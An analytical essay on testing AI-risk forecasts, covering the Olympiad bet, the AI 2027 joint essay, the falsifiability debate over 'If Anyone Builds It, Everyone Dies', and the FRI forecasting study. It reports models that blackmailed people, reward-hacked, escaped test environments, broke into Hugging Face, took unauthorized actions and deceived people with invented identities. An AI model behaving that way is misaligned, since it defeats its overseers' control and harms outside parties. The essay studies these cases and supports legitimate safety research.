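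The ratio of 2 compares two forecasters. What the result shows about takeoff depends on how much more probable a gold medal was if takeoff is going to be abrupt than if it is going to be smooth. Christiano wrote in advance that a win for Yudkowsky might raise his own probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. That would move the odds from 3 to 7 to even, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Combined with his overall estimate of 8% for an AI gold medal, this implies a 13% chance of gold if takeoff would be abrupt and 6% if it would be smooth.

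He also listed reasons why they would learn little from the result. The bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Few people had invested in automated theorem-proving, so his theory allowed sudden jumps there. And there was almost no trend to extrapolate. That probably explains why the two men found something to bet on, since they agreed wherever they could both extrapolate a trend. It also made the bet a poor test of whether trends continue smoothly.

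The 2025 result is even weaker evidence because that year's Olympiad had only one hard problem instead of the usual two. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale that runs up to about 50. The AI systems solved the five problems he rated between 5 and 25 and failed the one he rated 50. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that AI had already solved harder problems than those five. A version of Google's Gemini had solved one rated 30 that May, and AlphaProof, a specialized Google system, had solved one rated 40 the year before. The systems scored 35 points, the minimum for gold, so they might have missed it in a more typical year.

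Christiano had foreseen this too. He wrote that with four contests to choose from, one might well turn out to be easy for machines, and that this possibility made up most of his 8%.

Progress toward gold also looked fairly gradual. In 2024, Google's systems solved four of the six problems, enough for silver, but people first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, Google used a single model that read the problems in English and finished within the normal time, which Willison thought much more impressive. Epoch AI agrees that reliability really improved, because the 2025 systems had one attempt at each problem and their five proofs contained no logical gaps. That is a lot of progress for one year, but a slightly worse version did come first, as Christiano's theory implies it should.

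The medals are decent evidence that Christiano underestimated AI in mathematics, and much weaker evidence that AI progress will be abrupt. By 2025, even people who had followed the argument found it hard to see how the medals bore on the question of abrupt progress. One commenter on Christiano's post had lost track of what the two models behind the disagreement were.

### Two days at CSET

Thomas Larsen and Sayash Kapoor failed to find a strong near-term disagreement at a workshop in July 2025, the same month as the gold medals. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, hosted the workshop. Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, then wrote the first draft of the joint essay from conversations there and elsewhere. The *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams revised it until everyone agreed that it represented their views.

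Some of the agreement was recent. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2028. He must then have thought it at least as likely as not that strong AGI would arrive before 2029, and Kapoor could have bet against him. By November Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, and he was able to sign a statement that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. His colleagues Larsen and Eli Lifland had also moved their medians later, Larsen by two years and Lifland by four. Asterisk does not list Kokotajlo, who expected strong AGI soonest, among the workshop's participants.

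Much of the rest is worded so cautiously that it could hardly turn out wrong. The signatories called the benchmark results they forecast for 2027 or 2028 only "possible", so they will not have been wrong if AI falls short in 2028. They were specific about the tests, which include every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. A single system would have to achieve the results without separate tuning for each test. They thought it might also do so on puzzle tests, such as ARC-AGI, that have "AGI" in their names.

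The same goes for booking a flight. The signatories wrote only that continued failures at the end of 2029 would not leave them "that surprised". The *AI 2027* team thinks developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years, and plausibly within five, while Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan expect it to take much longer. People could test this disagreement, though perhaps not until the mid-2030s.

### How the shared expectations fared in 2026

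The essay's forecast that AI will not be able to "independently discover new science" by early 2029 is firmer. Whether the fluid-flow and Riemann proofs have already contradicted it depends on what "independently" means and whether mathematics is a science.

The solution to the fluid-flow problem is a stronger case for independence than the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because Levent Alpöge guided Claude through the search for the proof. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents found the fluid-flow solution in 88 hours. People chose the problem and set up the agents, but a scientist who accepts a problem from a supervisor can still make an independent discovery. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

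Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably argue for leaving mathematics out. They think slow feedback from the real world is what holds AI back, so their theory would allow AI to advance fastest in mathematics, where software can check a formal proof without waiting for chemical reactions or patients. If that is right, the prediction is still open, and the test is whether AI discovers a new drug or material without people directing the work.

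But the essay does not exclude mathematics, and most readers in November 2025 would surely have counted a solution to a Millennium Prize problem as a discovery. On an ordinary reading, the prediction failed more than two years before its target date.

The signatories were not the only ones to miss this. In July 2025, just after the Olympiad results, the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon, and answered "Obviously not", in a passage that Willison quoted. Litt pointed out that Olympiad contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, whereas good research takes months or years. He added that some or all of the obstacles might soon disappear, and the proof came 16 months later.

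A less noticed expectation also looks doubtful. Both teams wrote in Asterisk that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool and would not be able to operate by itself for long periods. They didn't say how long, so it is debatable whether 88 hours counts. They also expected that automating one part of AI research would speed up the whole only moderately, because some other part would then hold it back, but they didn't say how much of a speedup would count as moderate.

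It is too early to grade the claims about 2029. Strong AGI has not arrived, but the period still has two years to run.

### Why a shared miss does not pick a winner

If both sides had given AI a 10% chance of discovering new science by 2026, the likelihood ratio would be 0.10 ÷ 0.10, or 1, so the discovery would not favor either side.

The two sides probably had different probabilities in mind. The *AI 2027* team accepted the group of predictions about 2029 "only barely", so it may well have thought an early discovery more likely than Narayanan and Kapoor did. If the team would have said 20% and the other side 5%, the proofs would favor the team by 4 to 1. Those figures are invented, since the essay gives no probabilities for this prediction. Christiano and Yudkowsky also both expected AI to miss gold, but they had written down 8% and 16%, so their result still gives a definite ratio. A joint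 statement of what everyone expects omits the probabilities that would show which side thought the event less likely.

Both sides can still learn from a result that neither predicted. Before the Olympiad, Christiano planned to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40% if an AI won a gold medal. People in both camps who were surprised by the proofs of 2026 likewise have reason to expect powerful AI sooner. If they all update this way, they may still disagree about as much as before on whether it will be a catastrophe.

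### The promised metrics

The two teams ended their essay by saying they were working together on metrics to help tell their two futures apart before either arrived. A commenter asked what observable evidence in the next two or three years would most change each side's mind.

The *AI 2027* team expects automated AI research to speed up progress dramatically. Narayanan and Kapoor expect outside bottlenecks to prevent this, but they accept in a footnote to the essay that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. The speed of AI research as AI takes over more of it is therefore an obvious thing to measure, and the two sides' predictions about it might differ before strong AGI exists. To bet on this, they would still need to agree on how much faster research must become, by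 what date, and who would measure it.

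## Is a risk argument without near-term predictions unfalsifiable?

Paul Christiano complained in 2021 that someone whose view yields no near-term predictions can't keep claiming that events have proved it right. In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Two months later, Matthew Barnett and his co-founders at Mechanize made a harsher version of Christiano's charge, writing that the book's method was closer to theology than to science.

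They want a theory of how training shapes an AI's motives that has passed some test on existing systems. By their count, the chapter on why AI would acquire the wrong goals contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens, more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company whose AI is called Mink, and effectively no research on real models. They write that the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence.

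They also object to the way Yudkowsky and Soares discount good behavior. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody takes that seriously without specific evidence. The comparison leaves out that AI systems are trained to behave well. If the office had spent months rewarding the coworker for every friendly gesture and correcting every unfriendly one, the cookies would be weaker evidence of the coworker's character.

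The last part of the charge concerns the record of Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about AI long before language models existed. Barnett and colleagues say the two did not foresee such models or expect AI this capable to be easy to make friendly, and have since described each new development as compatible with what they believed all along.

### What would count against the book?

Karl Popper proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that a theory belongs to empirical science only if it rules out something that people could observe. A theory can meet this standard before anyone has made the relevant observation. Popper used the standard to separate science from other kinds of thinking, and he did not hold that an unfalsifiable claim must be false.

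The word "unfalsifiable" can cover three different faults. A claim is untestable in principle if no possible observation would count against it. It is untested so far if people know what would count against it but haven't been able to check. It is too vague to test if its supporters haven't said what they expect to see.

The claim in the book's title is testable in principle, because it would be false if somebody built superintelligence with methods like today's and people were still alive decades later. It is untested so far, and the only direct test would be to build superintelligence, which the authors want to prevent. That is presumably why Barnett and his coauthors wrote "functionally".

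The book's implications for present-day models are vaguer. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the preferences of a mature AI are "practically impossible to predict", and someone who believes that is hard to surprise. Barnett and colleagues think the theory would most naturally predict that people will catch today's models plotting to kill everyone. A supporter of the book who writes as S.K. disagrees in a point-by-point reply, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, arguing that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a model would gain nothing by trying. Critics and supporters can't agree on what the theory predicts even about systems that anyone can use, which shows that the book leaves some of its predictions unstated.

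In *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares look past ordinary helpfulness to how models behave in strange, high-pressure situations, where "the weirdness keeps leaking out anyway". This implies that if developers of current systems keep using the same methods, their models should keep misbehaving in situations that training did not cover.

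Anyone who counts such leaks as evidence for the theory has to count their absence against it. Yudkowsky explained the rule himself in a 2007 essay, "Conservation of Expected Evidence". Suppose a reader gives the theory 50% and thinks there is an 80% chance that the next model will misbehave badly under pressure. If misbehavior would raise the reader's estimate to 60%, good behavior must lower it to 10%, because the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, have to average out at the starting point:

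0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%

The more confidently someone expects AI to misbehave, the more a record of good behavior should count against their view. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how good the record would have to be to make them doubt theirs, and they warn that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence at all. They may be right, but the warning weakens the evidence from bad behavior as much as the evidence from good behavior.

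The charge of unfalsifiability predates the book. In a discussion of an earlier post, *The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, one defender of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) rejected it but conceded that Bostrom's book would have been more impressive if it had made bold near-term predictions that came true.

### Testing the argument one premise at a time

A conditional argument can be tested through its premises before its conclusion is settled. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, set out its case as separate premises in August 2025. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI ability will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence will very probably pursue goals, that they will very probably be the wrong goals, and that building such a system would be lethally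 dangerous.

Near-term events could have counted against the first of these premises, but they didn't. The premise would look weak if AI had stalled at about the level of the best human players in game after game, or had learned everything in the mathematics textbooks and then stopped. Instead, in about a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best, and by late 2026 AI had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations.

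Refuting any one premise would defeat the argument, so it is open to refutation now. But support for one premise doesn't establish the others. A person can accept everything MIRI says about Go and still think developers will give a superintelligence goals that people can live with.

That makes the premise about goals the important one, and it is disputed on technical grounds. Barnett and colleagues use their contrast between training and evolution to argue that developers should get roughly what they train for. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of their essay replied that developers adjust a network's parameters only through a simple formula for scoring the output and a standard rule for updating the network, both of which would easily fit into DNA. If so, developers' fine control over the network is mostly theoretical. Researchers can study this question today by training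 a model toward some disposition and then testing how well that disposition holds up in situations the training didn't include.

Another reply is that a claim can be sound before its subject exists. An engineer can tell from a drawing that a bridge would collapse under a freight train. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) describes the book's thesis as an "easy call" of this sort, which people can make even though they can't predict what AI will be like in a few years.

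The engineer relies on measurements from many broken steel samples, and can say how far the bridge will sag under half the load. The book's argument has no equivalent of either, and Barnett and his coauthors are in effect asking for the second. A defender of the book could answer that AI may be more like cast iron, which, unlike steel, hardly bends before it snaps. But engineers know how the two metals differ because they have broken pieces of both, and nobody has done anything comparable with minds.

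### Are the drives alien or human?

Yudkowsky and Soares cite current models as evidence, so the charge that they offer nothing empirical is too strong. Besides the cheating and the antisemitic chatbot, the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists an early version of Claude Opus 4 that blackmailed people and left itself secret notes, an update that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, and chatbots that fed users' delusions. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models showed, or at least acted out, a willingness to kill a person to avoid an update.

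Barnett and colleagues, who see all of this as human behavior, add that it is as rare in models as it is in people. S.K. has a good reply about the antisemitic chatbot. Its behavior looks human, but according to S.K., an xAI employee had merely told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and almost no ordinary person given that instruction would start calling himself "MechaHitler".

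The website has a second list that fits the word "alien" better. Language models left to talk to each other drift into strange gibberish. GPT-5 writes bad prose that other models rate as delightful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, playing Minecraft, repeatedly walled players into a small box to protect them. S.K. adds the fascination with spirals that GPT-4o shared with some Claude models. Human counterparts to these behaviors are hard to find, but most of the behaviors look silly and are fairly harmless, while the dangerous examples tend to look human. This pattern fits poorly with a theory that requires drives to be both alien and dangerous.

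A commenter on the forum called the word "alien" a red herring, since a human with superhuman intelligence would also be dangerous. S.K. agrees that human drives would be little comfort, because making AI safe would then be no easier than stopping the Germans from embracing Nazism. Another commenter objected that anyone who drops the claim that AI would have alien drives is no longer making Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. That seems right. The new argument may be better, but it can't support the same near-certainty, because human motives have often turned out well enough.

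The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, doubts that AI motives will be very alien, because models first learn from a huge amount of human writing and so acquire concepts such as honesty early. He also thinks the question matters less than the book assumes. In his view, developers need only an AI that follows instructions in safe ways, an aim that tolerates more error than building one whose long-term goals would be safe to pursue to the limit. An advantage of his version is that people can check it on every new model.

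### How to rescue a theory honestly

Pierre Duhem pointed out in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone. The test also relies on assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings, and when it fails, one of those assumptions could be wrong instead of the hypothesis. W. V. Quine went further in 1951 and argued that people can hold on to any statement if they change enough of their other beliefs.

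Scientists are sometimes right to keep a theory when observations seem to contradict it. In the 1840s, Uranus was not following the orbit predicted from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, gave up the assumption that all the planets were known, and calculated where another would have to be. Observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot in 1846. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. Imre Lakatos judged research programs by the results of such repairs. He called a program progressive if its repairs predict new facts, some of which turn out to be true, and degenerating if they only account for facts already known.

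S.K.'s explanation of why current models aren't plotting against anyone relies on the assumptions that models can often tell when they are being tested and that they are unlikely to try to escape unless they know they can. Both assumptions are respectable repairs in Lakatos's sense, because researchers can check them. The repairs would degenerate only if supporters introduced new ones each time the old ones failed.

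It is harder to say whether MIRI's own program has been progressive. In the same forum discussion, one commenter argued that Yudkowsky doesn't deserve credit for predicting the failures of today's models, because researchers had seen such failures before he predicted them. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding toward a goal but not penalized for riding away from it, so it learned to ride in circles. Developers now call this reward hacking. By Lakatos's standard, predicting a fact that was already known counts for little, though predicting that the problem would persist in far more capable systems might count for something.

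Other concerned forecasters have made more predictions that can be checked soon. *AI 2027*, which also ends badly in one of its branches, contains many dated predictions, and Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded the first batch in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the forecast pace. By July their preliminary figure was 75%. Readers could therefore see how much the forecast had overestimated the pace. The grades test the forecast of how quickly AI will improve, but they provide little evidence about what goals it will have.

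Setting a date does not make a risk argument testable unless someone also specifies what to look for. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) proposed that people focused on doom should seriously reconsider if 2028 arrives and the situation feels "basically like it does today". Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, which automatically sells a share once it falls to a set price, but admitted to not knowing how to define the equivalent of that price.

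### The same test for "problems get fixed"

Barnett and colleagues' own theory is that developers make technology safe by releasing it, seeing what goes wrong and correcting the next version. They point out that language models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without anyone discovering a "solution to AI alignment". This is good evidence about that period, but as a forecast the theory has the faults they find in the book. Fixed problems confirm it, while unfixed ones don't count against it because developers are still working on them. Only a problem that killed everyone would refute the theory, and nobody would be alive to record that result.

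Some problems have lasted a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people still find ways to make new models ignore their rules, often within hours of release, despite companies' efforts to prevent it. Reward hacking is an even older problem. Researchers could presumably have fixed the 1998 cyclist by changing its rewards, but the same kind of failure has returned in system after system. MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments it uses to train its production models for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Developers are fixing reward hacking if one counts the individual cases they resolve, but not if the test is whether this kind of failure has stopped.

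Even a successful fix can fit both theories. S.K. quotes Yudkowsky as giving a decent chance that companies will get chatbots to stop feeding delusions, through patches that "push the weirdness further from view". If they succeed, Barnett's side can call the result a repair and Yudkowsky's side can call it a cover-up. S.K. mentions a finding that might help distinguish the two. In tests from August 2025, Kimi K2 encouraged delusions the least, and its developers had trained it on checkable tasks and self-criticism rather than on pleasing people. If a change in the training method removes a problem across many situations, including ones nobody patched, it is less convincing to say that the problem was pushed "further from view".

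Skeptics have also changed their objections after the fact. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander recalls people dismissing arguments about AI for assuming that someone could "magically" raise billions of dollars for computing or make AI a thousand times larger. Companies then did such things by ordinary means.

| Claim | What would count against it | Status |
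|---|---|---|
| AI ability doesn't stop at the human level | Progress stalls near the best humans in one field after another | Tested, and holding up |
| Training gives AI unintended drives that show under pressure | Models behave well in unfamiliar situations that they don't recognize as tests | Too vague until someone says how well |
| Superintelligence built with today's methods would kill everyone | People live alongside one for decades | Untested, and too dangerous to test directly |
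| Developers will fix problems as they appear | A named problem outlasts a stated deadline | Too vague until someone names both |

S.K. also argues that building superintelligence would be a bad idea even if it had an 80% chance of bringing utopia and a 20% chance of killing everyone. That point would hold even if the skeptics were right about the evidence. Barnett and his coauthors criticize the claim that AI will almost inevitably kill everyone, but showing that such confidence is unjustified doesn't show that the probability is as low as 0.12%, the skeptics' estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

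### What the 2026 break-ins added

In May 2026, AI agents at OpenAI began escaping the environments meant to contain them. Moody (2026) recounts in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that some of them took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board while working on their tasks. In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, Pueyo counts more than 17,000 actions over four days and says neither company noticed for days.

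Anthropic's models had similar accidents. MINT Research reports three cases in which an outside contractor's test environment mistakenly gave Claude models access to the internet. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute provided access on purpose. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reports that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorized actions during that test, and that some invented human identities to deceive people.

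Yudkowsky and Soares had said that models would do things nobody intended once they were under pressure, and these models did. But their book also described the period before the danger as one when AI is "small and weak, and can't escape onto the internet". AI has now escaped onto the internet, and people survived. This doesn't refute the passage, because the same sentence goes on to self-improvement and new kinds of biotechnology, which are much harder. But the line between "before" and "after" now looks less sharp than the book made it. S.K.'s second assumption would suggest that the agents would wait until they could win. They didn't wait, although they don't seem to have been trying to take over anything larger than their tasks.

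The events of summer 2026 also fit the intermediate period that Barnett and colleagues expected, in which AI can resist control only some of the time. Their essay listed reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, and breaking into a company to do better on a test is arguably a large-scale case of it. Neither side had published a probability that a model would enter a real company's systems during a test, so nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio the way they could for the Olympiad bet.

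Pueyo wrote that this was "exactly what doomers predicted" and that their other predictions had therefore become more likely. That follows only for predictions that share a premise with the one that came true. The break-ins are good evidence that a capable model with a narrow goal will get past barriers its developers thought were secure, but much weaker evidence that a stronger model would want to get rid of people. The details also surprised people who take the danger seriously. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she was surprised and called the incident "a major warning shot". Platformer reports that Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger long worried about AI, said such a story would have seemed "too on the nose" on LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's ideas took shape.

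The argument about alien and human drives resumed almost at once. Mawson (2026), in *AI breaks through to the other side*, presented the models as mimicking dubious human behavior. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, was struck in *Import AI 471* by how unlike humans the agents were. They had cooperated as a swarm, and some had sacrificed themselves for the others, which Clark considers something humans have historically been very bad at. On the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's screen name) and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, also emphasized agents that chose leaders and investigated their own mortality. Moody thinks that even the word "rogue" treats software too much like a person.

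On a plainer reading, the attack was what Astral Codex Ten called a textbook case of an AI "pursuing task-success-based goals in unintended ways". Anthropic similarly blamed its own incidents on poor containment, motivated reasoning and the reckless pursuit of a narrow objective. If a noticeable share of training environments reward the wrong thing, the AIs may have learned this recklessness in training. Developers would then be getting what they train for, as Barnett and his coauthors say, without getting what they want, as Yudkowsky and Soares say.

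Anthropic has since changed its containment, monitoring and training, so the claim about fixing problems can now be roughly tested. If later models stop breaking into real systems, Barnett's side can count that as a fix. S.K. could reply that the models had only become better at recognizing tests. Repeating the cybersecurity tests could separate the two explanations if the model could not tell it was being tested and each side wrote down beforehand how often it expected the model to attack.

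## How much of the disagreement could events before 2030 settle?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) paid the 22 people in its 2023 study to look for events that would change their minds about AI risk. They estimated how likely each event was, and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls this an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. FRI released the results in March 2024, and a version appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

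### Eight weeks of argument

The eleven skeptics came from FRI's 2022 tournament, the XPT, where each had put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% and had argued well for it. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. FRI found the eleven concerned forecasters by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, for recommendations, then searching more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. It sought people with estimates above 10%, though two recruits started at 9% and 4%.

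In the study, an existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

Participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Together with FRI's staff, they proposed about 250 possible cruxes. FRI turned the best into 33 questions that people answered in ten minutes or less, and four that they spent about an hour on. All but one of these resolve by 2030.

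| Estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

No concerned participant raised an estimate. Five skeptics raised theirs, four lowered theirs, and another corrected a typing error. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have kept the groups apart, since in a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did.

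Small shifts are common in projects like this. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents whether anyone's beliefs had changed. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

### What an answer is worth to one person

Rosenberg and colleagues measure a crux by its value of information (VOI), which is how much a forecaster expects their logarithmic score on the catastrophe question to improve once they know the answer to the crux. VOI weights each possible change of mind by its probability. A war between superpowers would alarm many forecasters, so it could change their minds a lot, but someone who gives it a one-in-a-thousand chance can't expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it breaks out.

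The calculation starts from a standard measure of how far one probability, p, is from another, q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If someone believes p but reports q, it gives the amount by which they should expect their score to suffer. VOI averages it over the two possible answers, using logarithms to base 10:

VOI = P(yes) × D(forecast if yes, forecast now) + P(no) × D(forecast if no, forecast now)

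The report illustrates the size of the effects with one concerned forecaster and one skeptic. Each has found a crux with a 20% chance of happening.

| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast now | 25% | 1% |
| Forecast if the crux happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Average of the two | 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.0% | 0.2 × 3.37 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 1.0% |
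| VOI | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Highest possible VOI | 0.244 | 0.0243 |
| Share of the highest possible | 5.2% | 9.5% |

Each forecaster's average equals their starting forecast, as conservation of expected evidence requires. Good news would cut the concerned forecaster's estimate by three quarters, and bad news would more than triple the skeptic's.

The concerned forecaster's value of information (VOI) is more than five times the skeptic's, but the skeptic, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, is already fairly sure of the outcome and so had less to learn. The report therefore also divides each VOI by the highest VOI possible for that person, which is what they would gain from learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The skeptic's question scores higher on this measure.

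These two cases are close to what the participants found. When FRI picked out the best question for each person, the median question was worth 5.3% as much as an oracle to the concerned group and 9.5% as much to the skeptics. A question worth a tenth as much as an oracle moves the skeptic in the table from 1% to only 3.4% or 0.4%, depending on how it resolves, and both are far below the concerned forecaster's 25%.

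### What an answer does to a gap

Two people can each learn a lot from an answer and end up as far apart as before. FRI's second measure, value of discrimination (VOD), is about the distance between them. It adds up the divergence in both directions, which simplifies to a short formula for forecasts a and b:

disagreement = D(a, b) + D(b, a) = (a − b) × log(odds of a ÷ odds of b)

VOD is the disagreement now minus the disagreement the two should expect after the answer:

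VOD = disagreement now − [P(yes) × disagreement if yes + P(no) × disagreement if no]

The two usually give different probabilities of a yes, so FRI combines them by taking the geometric mean of their odds. VOD is positive if the answer is expected to bring the pair closer together and negative if it is expected to move them further apart.

### The question about METR

The best shared crux was whether METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can do three things: make workable plans to copy themselves without direct human help, acquire the resources they need, and resist being shut down outside a controlled environment. Under FRI's question, the tests must take place in real conditions or a close simulation. The evaluators decide what counts as effective, and if they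 disagree, a panel works out what most of them believe.

FRI calculated VOD for all 121 pairings of a skeptic with a concerned forecaster. When the pairs are ranked by the share of their disagreement that resolving this question would remove, the median pair is two people FRI calls Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
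| Catastrophe forecast now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Their combined probability of a yes is 22.2%, so the gap they should expect afterward is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points,

about one point less than now. The report gives 1.2 points, because it takes the 5.35% by which the pair's disagreement falls on the logarithmic scale and applies that percentage to the 22.7 points. On either calculation about 95% of the gap survives.

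If the answer is yes, Yael and Blake would be further apart in percentage points than they are now, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly any more worried. They would move closer only if the answer is no and Yael becomes a little less worried after several more years of progress without these abilities appearing.

Even that small convergence depends on whose probabilities one uses. Yael's two forecasts average back to 22.9%, and Yael expects Blake to stay at about 0.2%, so Yael expects the gap to remain 22.7 points. Blake thinks a yes is less likely and so expects Yael to come down to about 21.1%, which would narrow the gap by 1.8 points. Each expects any narrowing to come from the other person, and the published figure is a compromise between their two estimates.

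The question would reduce disagreement more for other pairs. Riley, a concerned forecaster who put the risk at 30%, thought a yes was 55% likely, while Flint, a skeptic who put the risk at 1.1%, thought it was 1% likely. The answer would be expected to remove 23% of their disagreement, again mostly because Riley's estimate would fall to 24% on a no. One or the other version of the METR question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. The runner-up, whether an AI would write and release better AI-writing software without being asked, was best for seven.

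A yes would move many of the skeptics, raising their median estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Kim, who would go from 0.02% to 5%, wrote that an AI able to spread like a virus was "an incredibly scary thing". But the skeptics gave a yes only a 1% chance, so this possibility adds almost nothing to the average.

The concerned group disagreed about what a yes would mean. Five of them would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 points, while Ume's would fall from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that nobody would dare run such a test on a system that might really escape, and that a hostile system clever enough to pass would hide its abilities, so a model that openly showed them would probably be on our side. Others thought a yes would at least prove that the evaluators were doing their job, or would frighten governments into acting.

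### Why one question can't do much more

The Forecasting Research Institute had hoped for better cruxes, but points out that people who disagree a lot probably can't find a question that would remove most of their disagreement, because if there were one, they would already disagree less.

One of the report's invented examples shows what such a question would require. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it doesn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They will almost agree in 2030 whatever happens, because they disagree about extinction only because they disagree about growth in the next few years. They could have discovered this in an afternoon, and then compared their reasons for expecting the growth or not.

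Real opponents rarely disagree that sharply about the near term, and when they do, they tend not to agree on what the event would mean. For example, the two sides' median forecasts on the METR question are far apart, at 25% and 1%, but a yes would raise the median skeptic's estimate of AI risk only to 1%.

Arithmetic also limits how likely skeptics can think it is that their estimates will rise sharply. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Likewise, a skeptic at 0.12% can see at most a 0.6% chance of being persuaded to adopt the concerned group's 20%.

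This limit led one skeptic in the study to raise a forecast. The skeptic started at 0.000001% and told an opponent on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events over the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upward. In the skeptic's words, "Then the obvious occurred to me: maybe that means my forecast is too low." The skeptic multiplied the forecast by ten and later raised it again.

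Forecasters who are nearly sure they will learn little before 2030 could still change their forecasts a lot if an unlikely event happened. If AI caused two disasters of increasing size by 2030, the second killing at least 100,000 people or doing $10 billion of damage, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. The skeptics put the chance of two such disasters at about one in 400.

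### What each side wants to know

Each group's most valuable question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The skeptics wanted to know if, by 2030, the median XPT superforecaster would put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% or more. The concerned group wanted to know if at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Nate Soares, would say they had halved their risk estimates. The group gave this a 20% chance and would lower its own risk estimate to 6% if it happened. Participants probably assumed that people whose judgment they respected would only change their minds after seeing something new, and didn't mean that they would simply copy them.

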